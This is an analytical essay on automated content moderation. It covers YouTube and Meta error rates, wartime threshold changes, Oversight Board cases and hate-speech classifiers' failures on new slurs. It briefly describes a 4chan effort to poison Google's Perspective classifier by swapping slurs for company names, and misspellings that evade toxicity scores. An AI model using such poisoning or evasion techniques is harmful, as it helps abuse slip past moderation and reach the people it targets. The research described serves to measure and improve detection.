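The value of h was probably low. Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* reports that 42% of the removed videos had no views and another 24% had one to ten. Many of their owners may not have noticed the removal or cared much. The strike rule also gave them less reason to appeal, since a removal without a strike did not threaten the channel.

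It would be just as wrong to apply the 50% success rate to all the removals, which would imply 5.7 million mistakes. People are more likely to appeal when they think they have a case. Spam accounted for 3.2 million of the removals, and spammers can upload another video instead of appealing.

The change in the success rate is more informative than its level. The share of removals that owners appealed hardly moved, while the share of appeals that succeeded doubled, so removals had very probably become less accurate. YouTube could use that as a warning sign even without knowing the true error rate. It is a slow one, though, because owners have to appeal and reviewers have to decide, and YouTube had said in March that appeals would take longer. (It later put extra staff on them.)

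Appeals also catch only wrongful removals, because the owner of a harmful video that stays up has nothing to appeal. If YouTube had chosen to remove fewer videos, appeals would probably have fallen and their success rate might have stayed at 25%, however many harmful videos remained on the site.

### Facebook and Instagram

Rosen (2020), Facebook's vice president for integrity, acknowledged in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020* that with fewer reviewers the company had acted on less suicide and self-injury content on both Facebook and Instagram, and on less child nudity and sexual exploitation on Instagram. Over the same months, however, it acted on more than twice as much hate speech.

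The table shows how many pieces of content the company acted on. The third-quarter figures come from Rosen (2020), *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020*, which also slightly revised some of the second-quarter figures.

| | January to March | April to June | July to September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-injury, Instagram | 1.3 million | 277,400 | 1.3 million |
| Child nudity and sexual exploitation, Instagram | 1.0 million | 481,000 | 1.0 million |
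| Hate speech, Facebook | 9.6 million | 22.5 million | 22.1 million |
| Hate speech, Instagram | 808,900 | 3.2 million | 6.5 million |

Facebook had expanded its automatic detection of hate speech in Spanish, Arabic, Indonesian, English and Burmese, so the software could act on more posts without waiting for a person. The company still relied heavily on people to review content involving suicide and child exploitation. Tubefilter therefore oversimplified when it described YouTube as erring towards removal and Facebook towards leaving content up.

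Reviewers' decisions on individual posts also helped the software find identical or nearly identical copies of content that breaks the rules. Suppose that each image a reviewer confirms leads the software to ten copies. If nobody reviews the original, all eleven stay up. Losing reviewers can therefore reduce automatic removals too, which may partly explain why the Instagram figure fell by 79%.

The loss of reviewers doesn't explain every fall. Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide, Self-Injury* gives Facebook's own suicide and self-injury figures as 5 million in the last quarter of 2019, 1.7 million in the first quarter of 2020 and 911,000 in the second. Reviewers were at work until March, so something else must have caused most of the first, larger drop. The Instagram figures are better evidence of the effect of losing reviewers, because they fell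 sharply in the second quarter and recovered in the third.

A fall in actions could also mean that people were posting less harmful material. Facebook would normally check this by looking at prevalence, the share of all content views that go to posts that break the rules. Facebook's *Community Standards Enforcement Report August 2020* (2020) gives the prevalence of suicide and self-injury content only as below 0.05%, so the true figure could have doubled from 0.02% to 0.04% without changing what was reported. The shortage of reviewers, which made errors more likely, also made them harder to count, because Facebook put removing harmful content ahead of measuring it. It could not calculate prevalence at all that quarter for adult nudity or for violent and graphic content.

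Facebook also lost most of the information it usually got from appeals. It could not always offer appeals, but users could still tell the company that they disagreed, and Rosen says staff reviewed many of those complaints. The digital-rights group EFF found that Instagram's official number of appeals for the second quarter was zero.

By EFF's reading of the data, Instagram restored 16,200 pieces of content in the child nudity and exploitation category after appeals in the first quarter, but only 10 in the second. If it had restored the same share of removals as before, it would have restored about 7,800. An outsider who judged accuracy by restorations would have concluded that Instagram had almost stopped making mistakes, even though it had fewer people to prevent them.

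In the second quarter, Instagram restored 70 of the more than 380,000 pieces of terrorist content it removed, while Facebook restored 533,000 of 8.7 million. EFF blames the difference on the lack of appeals, but it also notes that no user appeal triggered Facebook's restorations, so access to appeals can't explain them. Facebook must have found the mistakes another way, perhaps by discovering one faulty rule that had removed many posts at once.

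### The reviewers return

YouTube began bringing more reviewers back in September 2020. Tubefilter's *YouTube Bringing More Human Mods Back To Work After Coronavirus-Related Pause* (2020) quotes Neal Mohan, then YouTube's chief product officer, who told the *Financial Times* that machines "couldn't be as precise as humans". He said the company had therefore decided to err on the side of protecting users, even if that meant removing somewhat more videos. Software still made most of the removals, but YouTube wanted people to make more nuanced decisions about hate speech, harassment and medical misinformation.

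YouTube had about 10,000 reviewers. Tubefilter asked how many had gone home and how many had returned, but had received no answer when it published. YouTube's public explanation focused on restoring human judgment and did not mention retraining the software or choosing a new removal threshold.

Rosen wrote in November that Facebook's review capacity was still below normal, but Instagram's enforcement figures for suicide and child exploitation content had returned to their first-quarter levels. The company was sending the most sensitive content to its reviewers first and had also improved its detection software. The recovery suggests that the work a platform gives its remaining reviewers can matter as much as how many it has, though Rosen did not separate the effect of this prioritization from that of the better software.

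### Replacing reviewers by choice

In 2025 and 2026, platforms again moved moderation work from people to software, this time by choice. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) relays a *Financial Times* report that AI was handling half of Meta's review tasks by June 2026 and that the company wanted to reach 90% by the end of the year. A Chinese summary of the same report, 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), says more narrowly that human review might fall by more than 90% for certain types of content, and that people usually handle appeals.

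The new systems are large language models, which are far more capable than the classifiers of 2020. Meta (2026) reported that in early tests they caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams, with a mistake rate more than 60% lower. Moving a threshold alone can't produce both improvements, so the new systems must have been better at telling violations from innocent posts, or have looked at posts that never reached the review teams. However, Meta chose which tests to publish, and this result covers a single category.

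Meta had also begun to publish a measure of accuracy that does not depend on appeals. Meta calls it enforcement precision, and it is the PPV of its removals, or the share that were correct. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) reported precision above 90% for Facebook and above 87% for Instagram, so about one removal in ten was wrong. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) reported around 91% for Facebook and 92% for Instagram by the end of the first half of 2026.

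These figures suggest that appeals may have revealed only a small share of the mistaken removals in 2020. If one in ten of YouTube's removals that spring had been wrong, YouTube would have removed 1.14 million videos by mistake, and appeals would have corrected only about one in seven of those mistakes. YouTube's real error rate could have been higher or lower, since the two companies have different rules and content.

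Precision on Instagram rose as AI took over more of the reviewers' work, so by this measure Meta has not repeated YouTube's experience. But a quarterly average can hide a short failure. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) mentions a bug in late 2025 that more than doubled false positives for a very brief period. If wrongful removals doubled for one week in a quarter whose precision was otherwise 90%, the quarterly figure would fall only to 89.3%.

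Precision also doesn't count the harmful posts that stay up, so Meta's prevalence estimates matter just as much. In the first half of 2026, the prevalence of adult nudity on Facebook fell from about 0.10% to 0.07%, which Meta credited to language models. Violent and graphic content became more common on both platforms, which Meta attributed to real-world events. In March, Meta announced that it was starting to use AI to help measure prevalence too. If similar models remove posts and check what remains, they may miss the same things, so a random audit by people would be a safer test.

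A year earlier, Meta had made the choice that YouTube rejected in 2020 and removed less content overall. It also loosened its hate-speech rules. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reports that Meta said it had halved its mistakes, while violent content, bullying and harassment increased on Facebook. Because the rules and the enforcement changed together, we can't tell how much of either result came from removing posts more cautiously.

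TikTok also announced plans in July 2026 to cut 300 jobs in Dublin, mostly in trust and safety, according to RMIT's *The Repost* (2026), which gives no error figures. One TikTok case from that spring shows how a mistake can survive an appeal. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact appealed against a decision on a video it had made to expose misinformation, and TikTok rejected the appeal. TikTok reinstated the video and called the decision a moderation error only after Full Fact published *Why is TikTok penalising content designed to highlight misinformation?* Until then, anyone counting successful appeals would have counted the decision as correct. Full Fact never learned whether a person had reviewed the video.

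## Lowered removal thresholds on Facebook and Instagram after 7 October 2023

Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, killing an estimated 1,200 people and taking about 240 hostages, and Israel began a military campaign in Gaza. Meta's reviewers were at work, but the war was sending them far more violent footage. In 2020, by contrast, the platforms had too few reviewers for a fairly normal flow of posts. In the three days after the attack, Meta removed or marked as disturbing more than 795,000 pieces of content, according to UPI (2023). It also lowered the scores at which its software removed posts from the region.

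### The same footage, posted for different reasons

*Meta replies to UN Working Group on business & human rights letter* (Sissons, 2024) described a surge in posts that broke Meta's rules on hate speech, incitement and graphic violence, alongside large volumes of permitted posts that discussed the war or raised awareness of it. A Hamas supporter might post a video of the attack to celebrate it, while a hostage's family might post the same video to plead for help.

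A classifier that mainly recognizes blood and bodies tends to give both posts similar scores. If more people start sharing such images to condemn or document violence, a given score no longer implies the same chance of a violation.

Suppose a platform lowers its removal threshold from 0.9 to 0.7 and so removes another 1,000 posts a day. In peacetime 800 of those posts break the rules, so the change removes four harmful posts for every innocent one. In wartime, people share half of those 800 to condemn what they show, which the rules allow. The same change now removes 400 harmful posts and 600 innocent ones. (All these numbers are invented.)

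### What Meta changed

Meta lowered the removal thresholds for four policies: violent and graphic content, hate speech, violence and incitement, and bullying and harassment. The Oversight Board reported that the change applied to content from Israel and Gaza in every language. Neither the Board's decisions nor Meta's later human rights reports give the old or new thresholds.

Axios' *Social media firms scramble to curb wartime misinformation* (2023) reported that Meta also lowered the threshold at which its software stopped recommending a post. This is milder than removal because the post stays up and the account's followers can still see it.

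Meta lowered its removal thresholds but relaxed some of its limits on how often accounts can post. It normally restricts accounts that post very frequently, because spammers do. In its human rights report for 2023, Meta (2024) explained that it had relaxed these limits because ordinary people were suddenly using its products much more. The company recognized that behavior that used to suggest a violation had become normal.

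To reduce the effect of mistakes, Meta did not give users strikes when software removed a copy of a known video, or for some other removals, such as certain kinds of graphic content. It did not say whether this exemption also covered posts removed under the lower hate-speech threshold. YouTube's similar rule in 2020 was broader.

### Two videos before the Oversight Board

In December 2023 the Board ruled on two removals in 12 days, the first time it had used its fast procedure.

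| | Al-Shifa Hospital video | Hostage video |
|---|---|---|
| Posted | Instagram, second week of November | Facebook, about a week after the attack |
| Policy | Violent and graphic content | Dangerous organizations and individuals |
| Removal | Automatic, based on a classifier score | Automatic, with a copy already in a bank of banned videos |
| Appeal to Meta | Software rejected it; no person looked | The decision describes none |
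| Removal under the rules of the time | Wrong | Correct |
| Outcome | Restored with a warning screen | Restored with a warning screen |

The first video showed people, including children, lying injured or lifeless after a strike on or near Al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza City. Its caption, in Arabic and English, blamed the Israeli army. Meta's rules banned videos showing internal organs outside a medical setting. After the Board picked the case, Meta reviewed the video again and could not tell whether it showed any organs. Meta said the post should have stayed up behind a warning screen even if it did, because the user had shared it to raise awareness.

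Software rejected the user's appeal because the classifier showed "a high confidence level" that the post broke the rules. This defeats much of the purpose of an appeal, since a classifier that misclassified a video once will probably do so again. The Oversight Board also noted that Meta's automatic systems did not seem able to put a warning screen on a graphic video posted to condemn violence. If so, the software could not have handled the video correctly, because it could only remove it or leave it up without a warning.

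The Board suggested that the lower threshold may have made the error more likely. That is possible, but the post's very high confidence score makes this less likely, because the post might have crossed the old threshold too. The case is much better evidence of harm from removing people from the process than of harm from lowering the threshold.

The second video showed a woman begging her kidnappers for her life as they drove her away on a motorbike. The caption urged people to watch it to understand the horror of the attack. Meta's rules prohibited footage that showed victims at the moment of a designated terrorist attack, even if the user condemned the attack. Meta wanted to protect the hostages' dignity and to stop people using the videos to promote Hamas.

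Meta had put a copy of this video in a Media Matching Service bank, a store of known files that software compares with new uploads. The software matches the video regardless of why someone posted it. A higher classifier threshold would probably not have kept this post up, since the match alone was enough to remove it.

What changed over the following weeks was the rule. Families were sharing the footage to campaign for the hostages' release, and the Israeli government and news organizations were using it to answer claims that the attack had not happened. The Oversight Board's *Hostages Kidnapped From Israel* sets out how Meta responded:

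- Around 20 October, it began to allow such videos, with a warning screen, from accounts on its "cross-check" list, whose posts get extra human review.
- On 16 November, it extended the exception to everyone, but only for new posts.
- On 5 December, it told the public.

Meta could therefore have removed an ordinary user's video on 15 November and allowed the same user to post it on 17 November. Anyone retraining a classifier on removal decisions from those weeks would have had identical videos with opposite labels.

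The Board accepted the original ban and found the exception justified, but it thought Meta had taken too long. It also objected to Meta applying the exception first to accounts on the cross-check list, because Meta had described that program as a way to prevent mistakes and was now using it to give selected accounts more permissive rules. In both cases, the Board approved of the warning screen but not of Meta's decision to stop recommending the restored video to adults.

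### Meta's reasons and the Board's objection

Meta argued that a lower threshold would catch harmful posts that might otherwise escape detection or that its reviewers would not have time to reach. In the first week, Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad were broadcasting videos of hostages, and there were serious fears that they would livestream executions. Sissons acknowledged that temporary measures could limit harmless or even helpful posts, and that many organizations had complained about this. She wrote that Meta therefore tried to keep the measures short and proportionate to the risk.

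The shortage of reviewers was also a serious constraint. Meta acted on 795,000 items in three days, or about 265,000 a day. Sending 5% of them to a person would have added more than 13,000 reviews a day, many needing someone who could read Arabic or Hebrew.

The Board objected to erring on the side of removal when a graphic post condemns or documents possible war crimes, though it did not dispute that a crisis can justify exceptional measures. In Gaza, journalists had limited access and internet connections kept failing, so videos from residents were an important source of news. Such posts could also contain information that people nearby needed for their safety. Withholding strikes protected the user's account, but it did not make the removed video available to others.

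The Board also distinguished the first days of the war from November, when Meta was still using the lowered removal thresholds. The Al-Shifa video did not show terrorists broadcasting their own atrocities, which had been the strongest reason for removing more content.

Meta's conduct gives this objection some support. On 16 November it decided it had enough reviewers to allow hostage videos from all users, yet its thresholds were still lowered 25 days later. This doesn't prove Meta could have restored the thresholds, because hostage videos were only a small part of the reviewers' work.

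In principle, Meta could have used software to look for captions condemning the violence in Gaza instead of moving a single cutoff. After an earlier case about a breast cancer campaign, it had improved its software's ability to read text on images. The Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* reports that over 30 days in early 2023, the improvement sent to human review 2,500 more posts that Meta would previously have removed. Similar software might have worked for the Gaza captions, but it would have taken time to build and added to the work of reviewers, who were already in short supply.

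### Arabic posts and the 2021 conflict

Meta had reason to expect that moderation mistakes would affect Arabic and Hebrew speakers unequally. After fighting between Israel and Palestinian groups in May 2021, it commissioned the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility (BSR) to examine its moderation. News Sniffer's *Meta struggles with moderation in Hebrew, according to ex-employee and internal documents* reports that BSR found Meta had penalized Arabic speakers more often than Hebrew speakers, even after accounting for their different numbers. Meta's software also flagged Arabic posts at a significantly higher rate.

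This was partly because Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew, so it could score hostile Arabic posts against a threshold but not hostile Hebrew ones. As a result, Meta removed too many Arabic posts and probably too few Hebrew ones.

Meta had launched a Hebrew classifier by the time of the 2023 war, but lowering the thresholds in all languages could still have affected some languages more than others. Suppose there are 100,000 innocent posts in each of Hebrew and Arabic, and that 0.5% of the Hebrew posts and 2% of the Arabic posts score between the new threshold and the old one. Meta would then wrongly remove 500 more Hebrew posts and 2,000 more Arabic posts. The Palestinian digital-rights group 7amleh pointed out that Meta had acknowledged using thresholds that may vary by language, and asked for details of the adjustments. Without those details, outsiders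 can't tell whether the 2023 change repeated the imbalance of 2021.

Human review of Arabic posts was also flawed because Meta's system treated Arabic as one language and sent posts to any Arabic moderator who was free, although dialects differ widely. In its final update on BSR's recommendations, Meta (2025) reported that it had launched a system in November 2024, 13 months after the war began, to send posts to moderators likely to understand the dialect. Meta says that the system increased the number of Sudanese posts reviewed and the precision of the decisions, but it gives no figures.

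The benefits of the lower thresholds are as hard to measure as the mistakes. BSR had recommended tracking the prevalence of attacks on particular groups, such as antisemitic and Islamophobic posts. The Oversight Board repeated the request in its *Multiple Case Decision* on the slogan "From the River to the Sea". Meta declined, citing limited resources. Those figures could have shown whether people saw fewer such posts after Meta lowered its hate-speech threshold.

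### Thresholds that stayed down

Meta had described the lower thresholds as temporary, but on 11 December 2023, 65 days after the attack, it had still not restored the earlier ones. The Board noted this in both decisions but set no deadline and made no new formal recommendation. PBS reported that Meta then announced it would publish no further updates on the hostage case because the Board had made no new recommendation.

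In its human rights report for 2023, published in September 2024, Meta listed the lower thresholds among its "temporary product measures" and acknowledged that they could limit discussion of world events. The report did not mention restoring the earlier thresholds. An update on Israel and Palestine published the same month (Meta, 2024) covered Arabic routing and additional Hebrew moderators but not thresholds.

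In December 2025, two years after the Board's rulings, Meta (2025) wrote in its human rights report for 2024 that it had "discontinued the temporary product changes introduced in 2023". Meta had classed the lower thresholds as temporary product measures, so this very probably means that it restored the earlier ones, and the context suggests that it did so by the end of 2024. The lower thresholds would then have lasted between two and fifteen months. Meta has not given the date or its reasons for the timing.

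In a different case, the Board had asked Meta to explain how it sets the thresholds for removing a post, sending it to a human reviewer or doing nothing. Meta marked the request as complete in its report on the second half of 2024, citing its general page on enforcement technology and an explanation of thresholds for restricting accounts. But an account threshold is a number of strikes, so explaining it doesn't show users what confidence level the software requires before it deletes a post. Meta had also not published the share of automatic removals that human reviewers later reversed, a figure the Board had requested well before the war.

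### A higher threshold in 2025

In January 2025 Meta announced that it would instead raise its thresholds, requiring much higher confidence before its software removed a post. For less serious violations, it would generally wait for a user report before acting. Meta estimated that one or two in every ten removals might be mistakes.

A company can halve its mistakes, as Meta reported it had, just by removing fewer posts. If it goes from 1,000 removals with 150 mistakes to 500 removals with 75, 15% of its removals are still mistakes.

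Meta's later precision figures, roughly 90% for both platforms, are more useful. Its January estimate had implied 80% to 90%, so precision seems to have improved modestly, if Meta measured both in roughly the same way. Some of the improvement may be due to Meta's new language models rather than the higher threshold.

A higher threshold would probably also leave more harmful posts up. It may therefore have contributed to the rise in violent content and harassment on Facebook in 2025, and to the 2026 rise in violent content that Meta attributed to real-world events. Meta could separate the two explanations by counting the violating posts in its random samples that scored between the old and new thresholds, but it has not published such a count.

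Meta's global precision figures also would not reveal another failure like the one in the Al-Shifa case. If 2% of removals came from a war zone and only half of those were correct, while precision elsewhere was 92%, overall precision would still be about 91%. The Board has asked Meta to publish error rates by country and language, which would show such a gap. At the end of 2024, Meta still listed that request as long-term work.

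## Hate-speech classifiers and new words

During the Gaza war, Meta's software processed familiar kinds of footage that people were posting for new reasons. The way people use words also changes. They coin insults, turn ordinary words into slurs, and adopt old slurs as names for themselves. A text classifier learns what words imply from labeled posts, so its scores reflect how people used those words when the posts were labeled.

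Most of the evidence on this problem comes from research datasets rather than live platforms. A rare exception, an audit of a live model at Twitter, deals mainly with harmless posts that scored too high.

### How a new slur escapes review

Suppose a platform removes posts that score above 0.9 and sends those between 0.3 and 0.9 to a human reviewer. A sentence containing a well-known slur scores 0.95. Someone then replaces the slur with a word that some users have only recently started using as an insult. The word was absent or harmless in the training data, and the rest of the sentence is unremarkable, so the post scores 0.08. It stays up, and no reviewer sees or labels it. When engineers retrain the model on reviewers' decisions, the new data contain no example of the word as an insult, so the next version gives the post much the same score.

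The platform's own tests may not reveal the gap. Suppose there are 1,000 hateful posts with familiar words and 200 with the new slur, and the system flags 900 of the first group and none of the second. Its true sensitivity is 75%. If the test set comes from posts that reviewers have seen, it contains none of the 200, and measured sensitivity is still about 90%.

The feedback loop is rarely completely closed, because users report posts and some platforms also label a random sample. A new slur may also appear beside older insults, which push the post into the review band, where a person can label it. New slurs are most likely to go undetected in otherwise polite sentences.

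### Where a live model got its labels

*A Keyword Based Approach to Understanding the Overpenalization of Marginalized Groups* (Yee, Schoenauer Sebag and colleagues, 2022) describes the training data for a model that scored every English tweet for "marginal abuse", meaning content that is unpleasant but may not break the rules. Twitter stopped recommending tweets that scored above a threshold to people who did not follow the tweet's author, but it did not use the model to delete anything.

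The model learned from 47,193 abusive tweets. About 83% (39,018) came from a sample of tweets that the model already in use had scored high or that users were likely to report. The other 8,175 came from a random sample of 386,590 tweets, weighted by how often people had viewed them. Tweets containing a new slur that the earlier model scored low would have had to enter the training data mainly through the random sample.

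If the slur appeared in one tweet for every thousand abusive ones, the random sample would contain about eight examples. Five people labeled each tweet, and the majority determined its label. If each had a 30% chance of knowing the new meaning, independently of the others, a majority would recognize it only 16% of the time. One or two of the eight tweets would get the right label, and the rest would go into the training data as evidence that the word is harmless.

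### Harmless posts with high scores

The same sampling can cause the opposite error. Suppose 1,000 tweets contain a slur that its targets now use among themselves, and only 50 of the tweets are abusive. If the labeled data include 45 of the abusive tweets but only 105 of the 950 harmless ones, 30% of the labeled examples are abusive, compared with 5% of all 1,000 tweets. The model learns to treat the word as a sign of abuse. Its high scores then influence which tweets Twitter labels next, a feedback loop that Yee and colleagues acknowledge.

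To find the affected words, the researchers compared the model's decisions at its live threshold with human labels. They then fitted a simple second model that used a tweet's words to predict whether it was a false alarm. The 350 words with the most weight, out of 6,313, included reclaimed slurs and names of groups, such as "gay", "Muslim" and "Black". They also included "racist", which people often use when they object to abuse, and places in the news, such as Palestine and Ethiopia.

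Twitter's researchers tried to correct the imbalance by adding about 46,000 randomly chosen tweets that contained the affected words. Fewer than one in five of these were abusive. For each word, they measured how often an abusive tweet without the word scored higher than a harmless tweet with it. The gap between the best and worst words on this measure shrank from 0.317 to 0.264, while the model's overall AUROC barely changed, from 0.963 to 0.961. Some words improved and others got worse, and the researchers could not find out why.

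More examples can't fully solve the problem, because the model's input was only the text of a single tweet, without information about who wrote it or to whom. That information often distinguishes a reclaimed slur from an attack. A word's meaning can also change more than once. Gay people in Hong Kong adopted the Chinese word for "comrade" as a name for themselves, and the local media then used it to mock them.

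*HateCheck* (2020), a set of short test sentences for hate-speech models, includes reclaimed slurs for this reason. Members of the groups concerned judged whether the examples were realistic, a check that labels from a general pool of reviewers don't provide.

### Ordinary words and altered spellings

Some new slurs are old words that keep their harmless meaning. In *HALTT*, Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026) collected more than 20,000 candidate terms from nine lists of abusive words and narrowed them down to 19 that have both a neutral and a derogatory sense. "Snowflake", for example, is the name of an ice crystal and also a political insult. Together, the 19 words have 117 senses, 73 of them neutral. A rule that raises the score of every post containing such a word would catch more insults, but it would also flag harmless posts such as weather forecasts.

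Some users have exploited this. Ali, Blackburn and Stringhini (2025), in *Evolving Hate Speech Online*, recount that in 2016 members of a 4chan message board began replacing slurs with the names of technology companies. They were trying to corrupt Perspective, a Google tool that scores how toxic a text is. If the tool had learned that those names were insults, it would have flagged a lot of ordinary talk about the companies.

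Altered spellings exploit a different weakness. Many language models break an unfamiliar string of letters into fragments. If someone changes a few letters of a slur or inserts punctuation, the model may never have associated the resulting fragments with abuse, although a person can still read the word at once. Ali and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which such changes significantly lowered Perspective's scores. *Hate Speech Detection on Social Media* (Keehnen, Kumova Metin and colleagues, 2026) found that spelling variations still misled the classifiers it tested.

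### Training on earlier posts and testing on later ones

Researchers usually test a classifier on a random split of a dataset, so it trains on posts from the same weeks as the test posts. A live system has to score posts written after its training data. Jin, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *Examining Temporal Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, compared the two situations on five datasets in four languages, using a random split and a chronological one. For the chronological split, they trained on the earliest 70% of posts, tested on the latest 15%, and used the posts in between to decide when to stop training. Both splits had the same share of abusive posts. The models were BERT-type neural networks, which interpret each word in the context of its sentence.

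| Dataset | Period covered | Sensitivity, random split | Sensitivity, later posts | PPV, random split | PPV, later posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, sexism and racism | 33 months | 84% | 40% | 83% | 88% |
| English, general abuse | 10 days | 84% | 77% | 89% | 86% |
| Italian, hate speech | 26 months | 50% | 31% | 65% | 52% |
| Spanish, hate speech | 10 months | 55% | 42% | 66% | 84% |
| Chinese, sexism | 8 years | 64% | 75% | 75% | 66% |

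In the first dataset, the model caught less than half as many abusive posts when tested on later posts as it did on a random split, but a larger share of its flags were correct. In a batch of 1,000 posts, 300 of them abusive, it would have flagged about 311 on the random split and 139 on the later posts. The number of abusive posts it missed would have risen from 48 to 179.

Much of the abuse in the later English tweets was aimed at contestants on the Australian television show *My Kitchen Rules*, whose names rarely appeared in the model's training data. The model often missed hostile tweets that named a contestant but contained no word for a woman or a girl. New slurs were not the main cause of the errors, but an unfamiliar name caused much the same problem, since the people labeling the tweets understood it using information the model didn't have.

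The dataset probably exaggerates how fast Twitter as a whole was changing, because its creators used the show as a search term. Researchers found the Chinese posts by searching for general terms such as "feminism". Those posts covered eight years, yet the model caught a larger share of the abuse in the later years.

Jin and colleagues tried removing words tied to particular topics. They measured the effect with F1, which combines sensitivity s and PPV as 2 × s × PPV / (s + PPV), and averaged it over the abusive and harmless classes. When they removed the most words, the gap between the random and chronological tests narrowed from 12.9 to 9.7 points. But the score on later posts also fell, from 74.7 to 72.1, and the gap narrowed only because the score on the random test fell more.

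### Twenty language models on dated posts

*Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models, from small open ones to OpenAI's GPT-4o, on 3,000 Reddit posts written between 2017 and 2022. For most models, F1 fell over the years for hateful posts and rose for harmless ones. The researchers attribute this to the models' reliance on older associations, such as linking "gammon" with ham rather than with a political insult.

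A simpler explanation for much of the decline is that hate speech became less common in the sample, which also affects F1. One small model, FLAN-T5-small, got an F1 of zero for hateful posts in every year because it labeled almost every post harmless. If q is the share of posts that are harmless, such a model has an F1 of 2q / (1 + q) for harmless posts. FLAN-T5-small scored 0.67 on this measure in 2017 and 0.83 in 2022, so the share of hateful posts must have fallen from about half to about 29%.

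With those shares, each model's sensitivity and false positive rate can be worked out from its two F1 scores:

| Model | F1 for hateful posts, 2017 and 2022 | Sensitivity, 2017 and 2022 | False positive rate, 2017 and 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| mT0-large | 0.50, 0.38 | 49%, 49% | 44%, 44% |
| Perspective | 0.49, 0.44 | 35%, 34% | 8%, 8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.76, 0.60 | 81%, 81% | 31%, 36% |
| FLAN-T5-xl | 0.75, 0.56 | 74%, 66% | 23%, 30% |

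By this calculation, mT0-large performed the same in both years, although Di Bonaventura and colleagues use it to illustrate the decline. GPT-4o caught the same share of hateful posts and raised somewhat more false alarms. FLAN-T5-xl caught a smaller share and raised more false alarms. With only 3,000 posts spread over six years, changes of a few points could be due to chance. The experiment therefore gives much weaker evidence of aging than the falling F1 scores suggest.

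### Sentences with newly coined words

A second experiment in *Hatevolution* tested new words more directly. The researchers replaced one word in each of 341 sentences with a recent coinage of the same meaning, such as "doomscrolling". Since the meaning stayed the same, the model's answer should have too.

Six of the 20 models changed their label in more than 10% of the pairs. GPT-4o changed it in 9.4%, or about 32 sentences, and Perspective in 2.9%, or about 10. OpenAI's moderation tool gave every sentence the same label, so its label never changed. Perspective also had the highest F1 in this test, so the largest model did not handle new words best.

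The test mainly measures whether an unfamiliar word changes how a model classifies a harmless sentence. Most of the coinages were not insults, and only about 6% of the sentences were hateful, an estimate based on the score of the tool that gave every sentence the same label. The results therefore don't show how often the models would miss a new slur.

Made-up words would make a stricter test, because they cannot have appeared in any model's training data. *Large language models can disambiguate opioid slang on social media* (2026) put fake drug slang into tweets about opioids, so that the models had to rely on context alone. Researchers could do the same with made-up insults.

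Di Bonaventura and colleagues also checked whether the models that did best on standard hate-speech benchmarks did best in these two experiments. The correlations between the rankings ranged from −0.31 to 0.19, and none was clearly different from zero. A platform therefore can't assume that the top model on an undated benchmark will perform best on new language, though the study included too few models to rule out a moderate relationship.

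### Slang that adults don't recognize

Teenagers' slang is a particular problem because the people who label posts are usually adults. In *Youth language and emerging slurs*, Fillies and Paschke (2025) tested three scientific models and one commercial model on hate terms emerging among young people and, for comparison, on established ones. They used a third test set to check for overfitting, meaning that a model had learned particular examples instead of the general use of the words. They found that youth language affected how well the classifiers worked, and they trained a new classifier for it. Their tests covered slurs in hateful posts, so they don't show how the new classifier treats the same words when friends use them as jokes.

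Labels can be wrong even when a person sees the post. *Understanding Gen Alpha's Digital Language* (2025) describes a growing gap between the youngest internet users and both the people and the AI systems meant to protect them. In *"Harmless to You, Hurtful to Me!"*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a dataset of language that young people in China find toxic. Whether they found a remark toxic depended partly on who said it. Existing detection methods became significantly more accurate when they used information about the speaker as well as the words.

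### Retraining on recent posts

Engineers can update a language model by training it on large amounts of recent unlabeled text, which is cheap, or on recent labeled posts. Röttger (2023) compared the two methods on social media comments in *Improving the Evaluation and Effectiveness of Hate Speech Detection Models*. Training on recent labeled posts improved classification. Training on recent unlabeled text made the model better at predicting missing words, but it improved classification no more than training on unlabeled text from the same site that was not matched to the period.

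The unlabeled text taught the model about news events, which were mostly irrelevant to the classification task. Jin and colleagues describe a similar result from Florio and colleagues, who found that Italian hate-speech classification improved greatly with added training data from close to the test period, but not with more data alone. Both results suggest that platforms need fresh labels, which the loop keeps them from getting for new slurs.

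Collecting new labeled examples of hate speech takes a lot of work because hate speech is rare. Keehnen and colleagues collected 10,826 English posts about the Euro 2024 football tournament from the social network Bluesky and identified only five clear cases. Their basic classifier caught two of the five and wrongly flagged 131 other posts, so reviewers would have had to read about 67 flagged posts for each hateful one. A version trained on cleaner text caught three but wrongly flagged 249. The same type of model had been about 90% accurate on a large benchmark.

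Paying people to write difficult examples is another way to get labels. *Hatevolution* included four versions of one model, three of which had trained on additional rounds of sentences written to make earlier versions misclassify them. All three did worse on the dated Reddit posts than the first version, possibly because the invented sentences differ too much from what people post.

### Finding slurs by the company they keep

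Ali and colleagues looked for new slurs without waiting for anyone to label posts. They represented each word as a vector, a list of numbers calculated from the words that usually surround it. Words that usually appear near similar words have vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how similar their directions are, and a cosine of 1 means the directions are the same.

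The researchers started with 749 known toxic words and collected others with a cosine similarity of at least 0.75 to one of them. They checked the candidates by hand and rejected 36% as harmless or irrelevant. With vectors from BERT, the list grew to 1,433 words. Adding it to a random forest, an older type of classifier, raised sensitivity from 74% to 93% and PPV from 74% to 86%. With another type, PPV rose from 69% to 90%, but sensitivity fell from 77% to 70%, so the classifier missed more hate speech.

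The researchers applied classifiers from a paper published in 2017 to another team's tweets, and gave the resulting fall in accuracy, from 90% to 76%, as evidence that language had changed. Differences in how the two teams chose and labeled their tweets are a more likely explanation, because the other team's tweets date from March and April 2017, according to Jin and colleagues, which left little time for the language to change.

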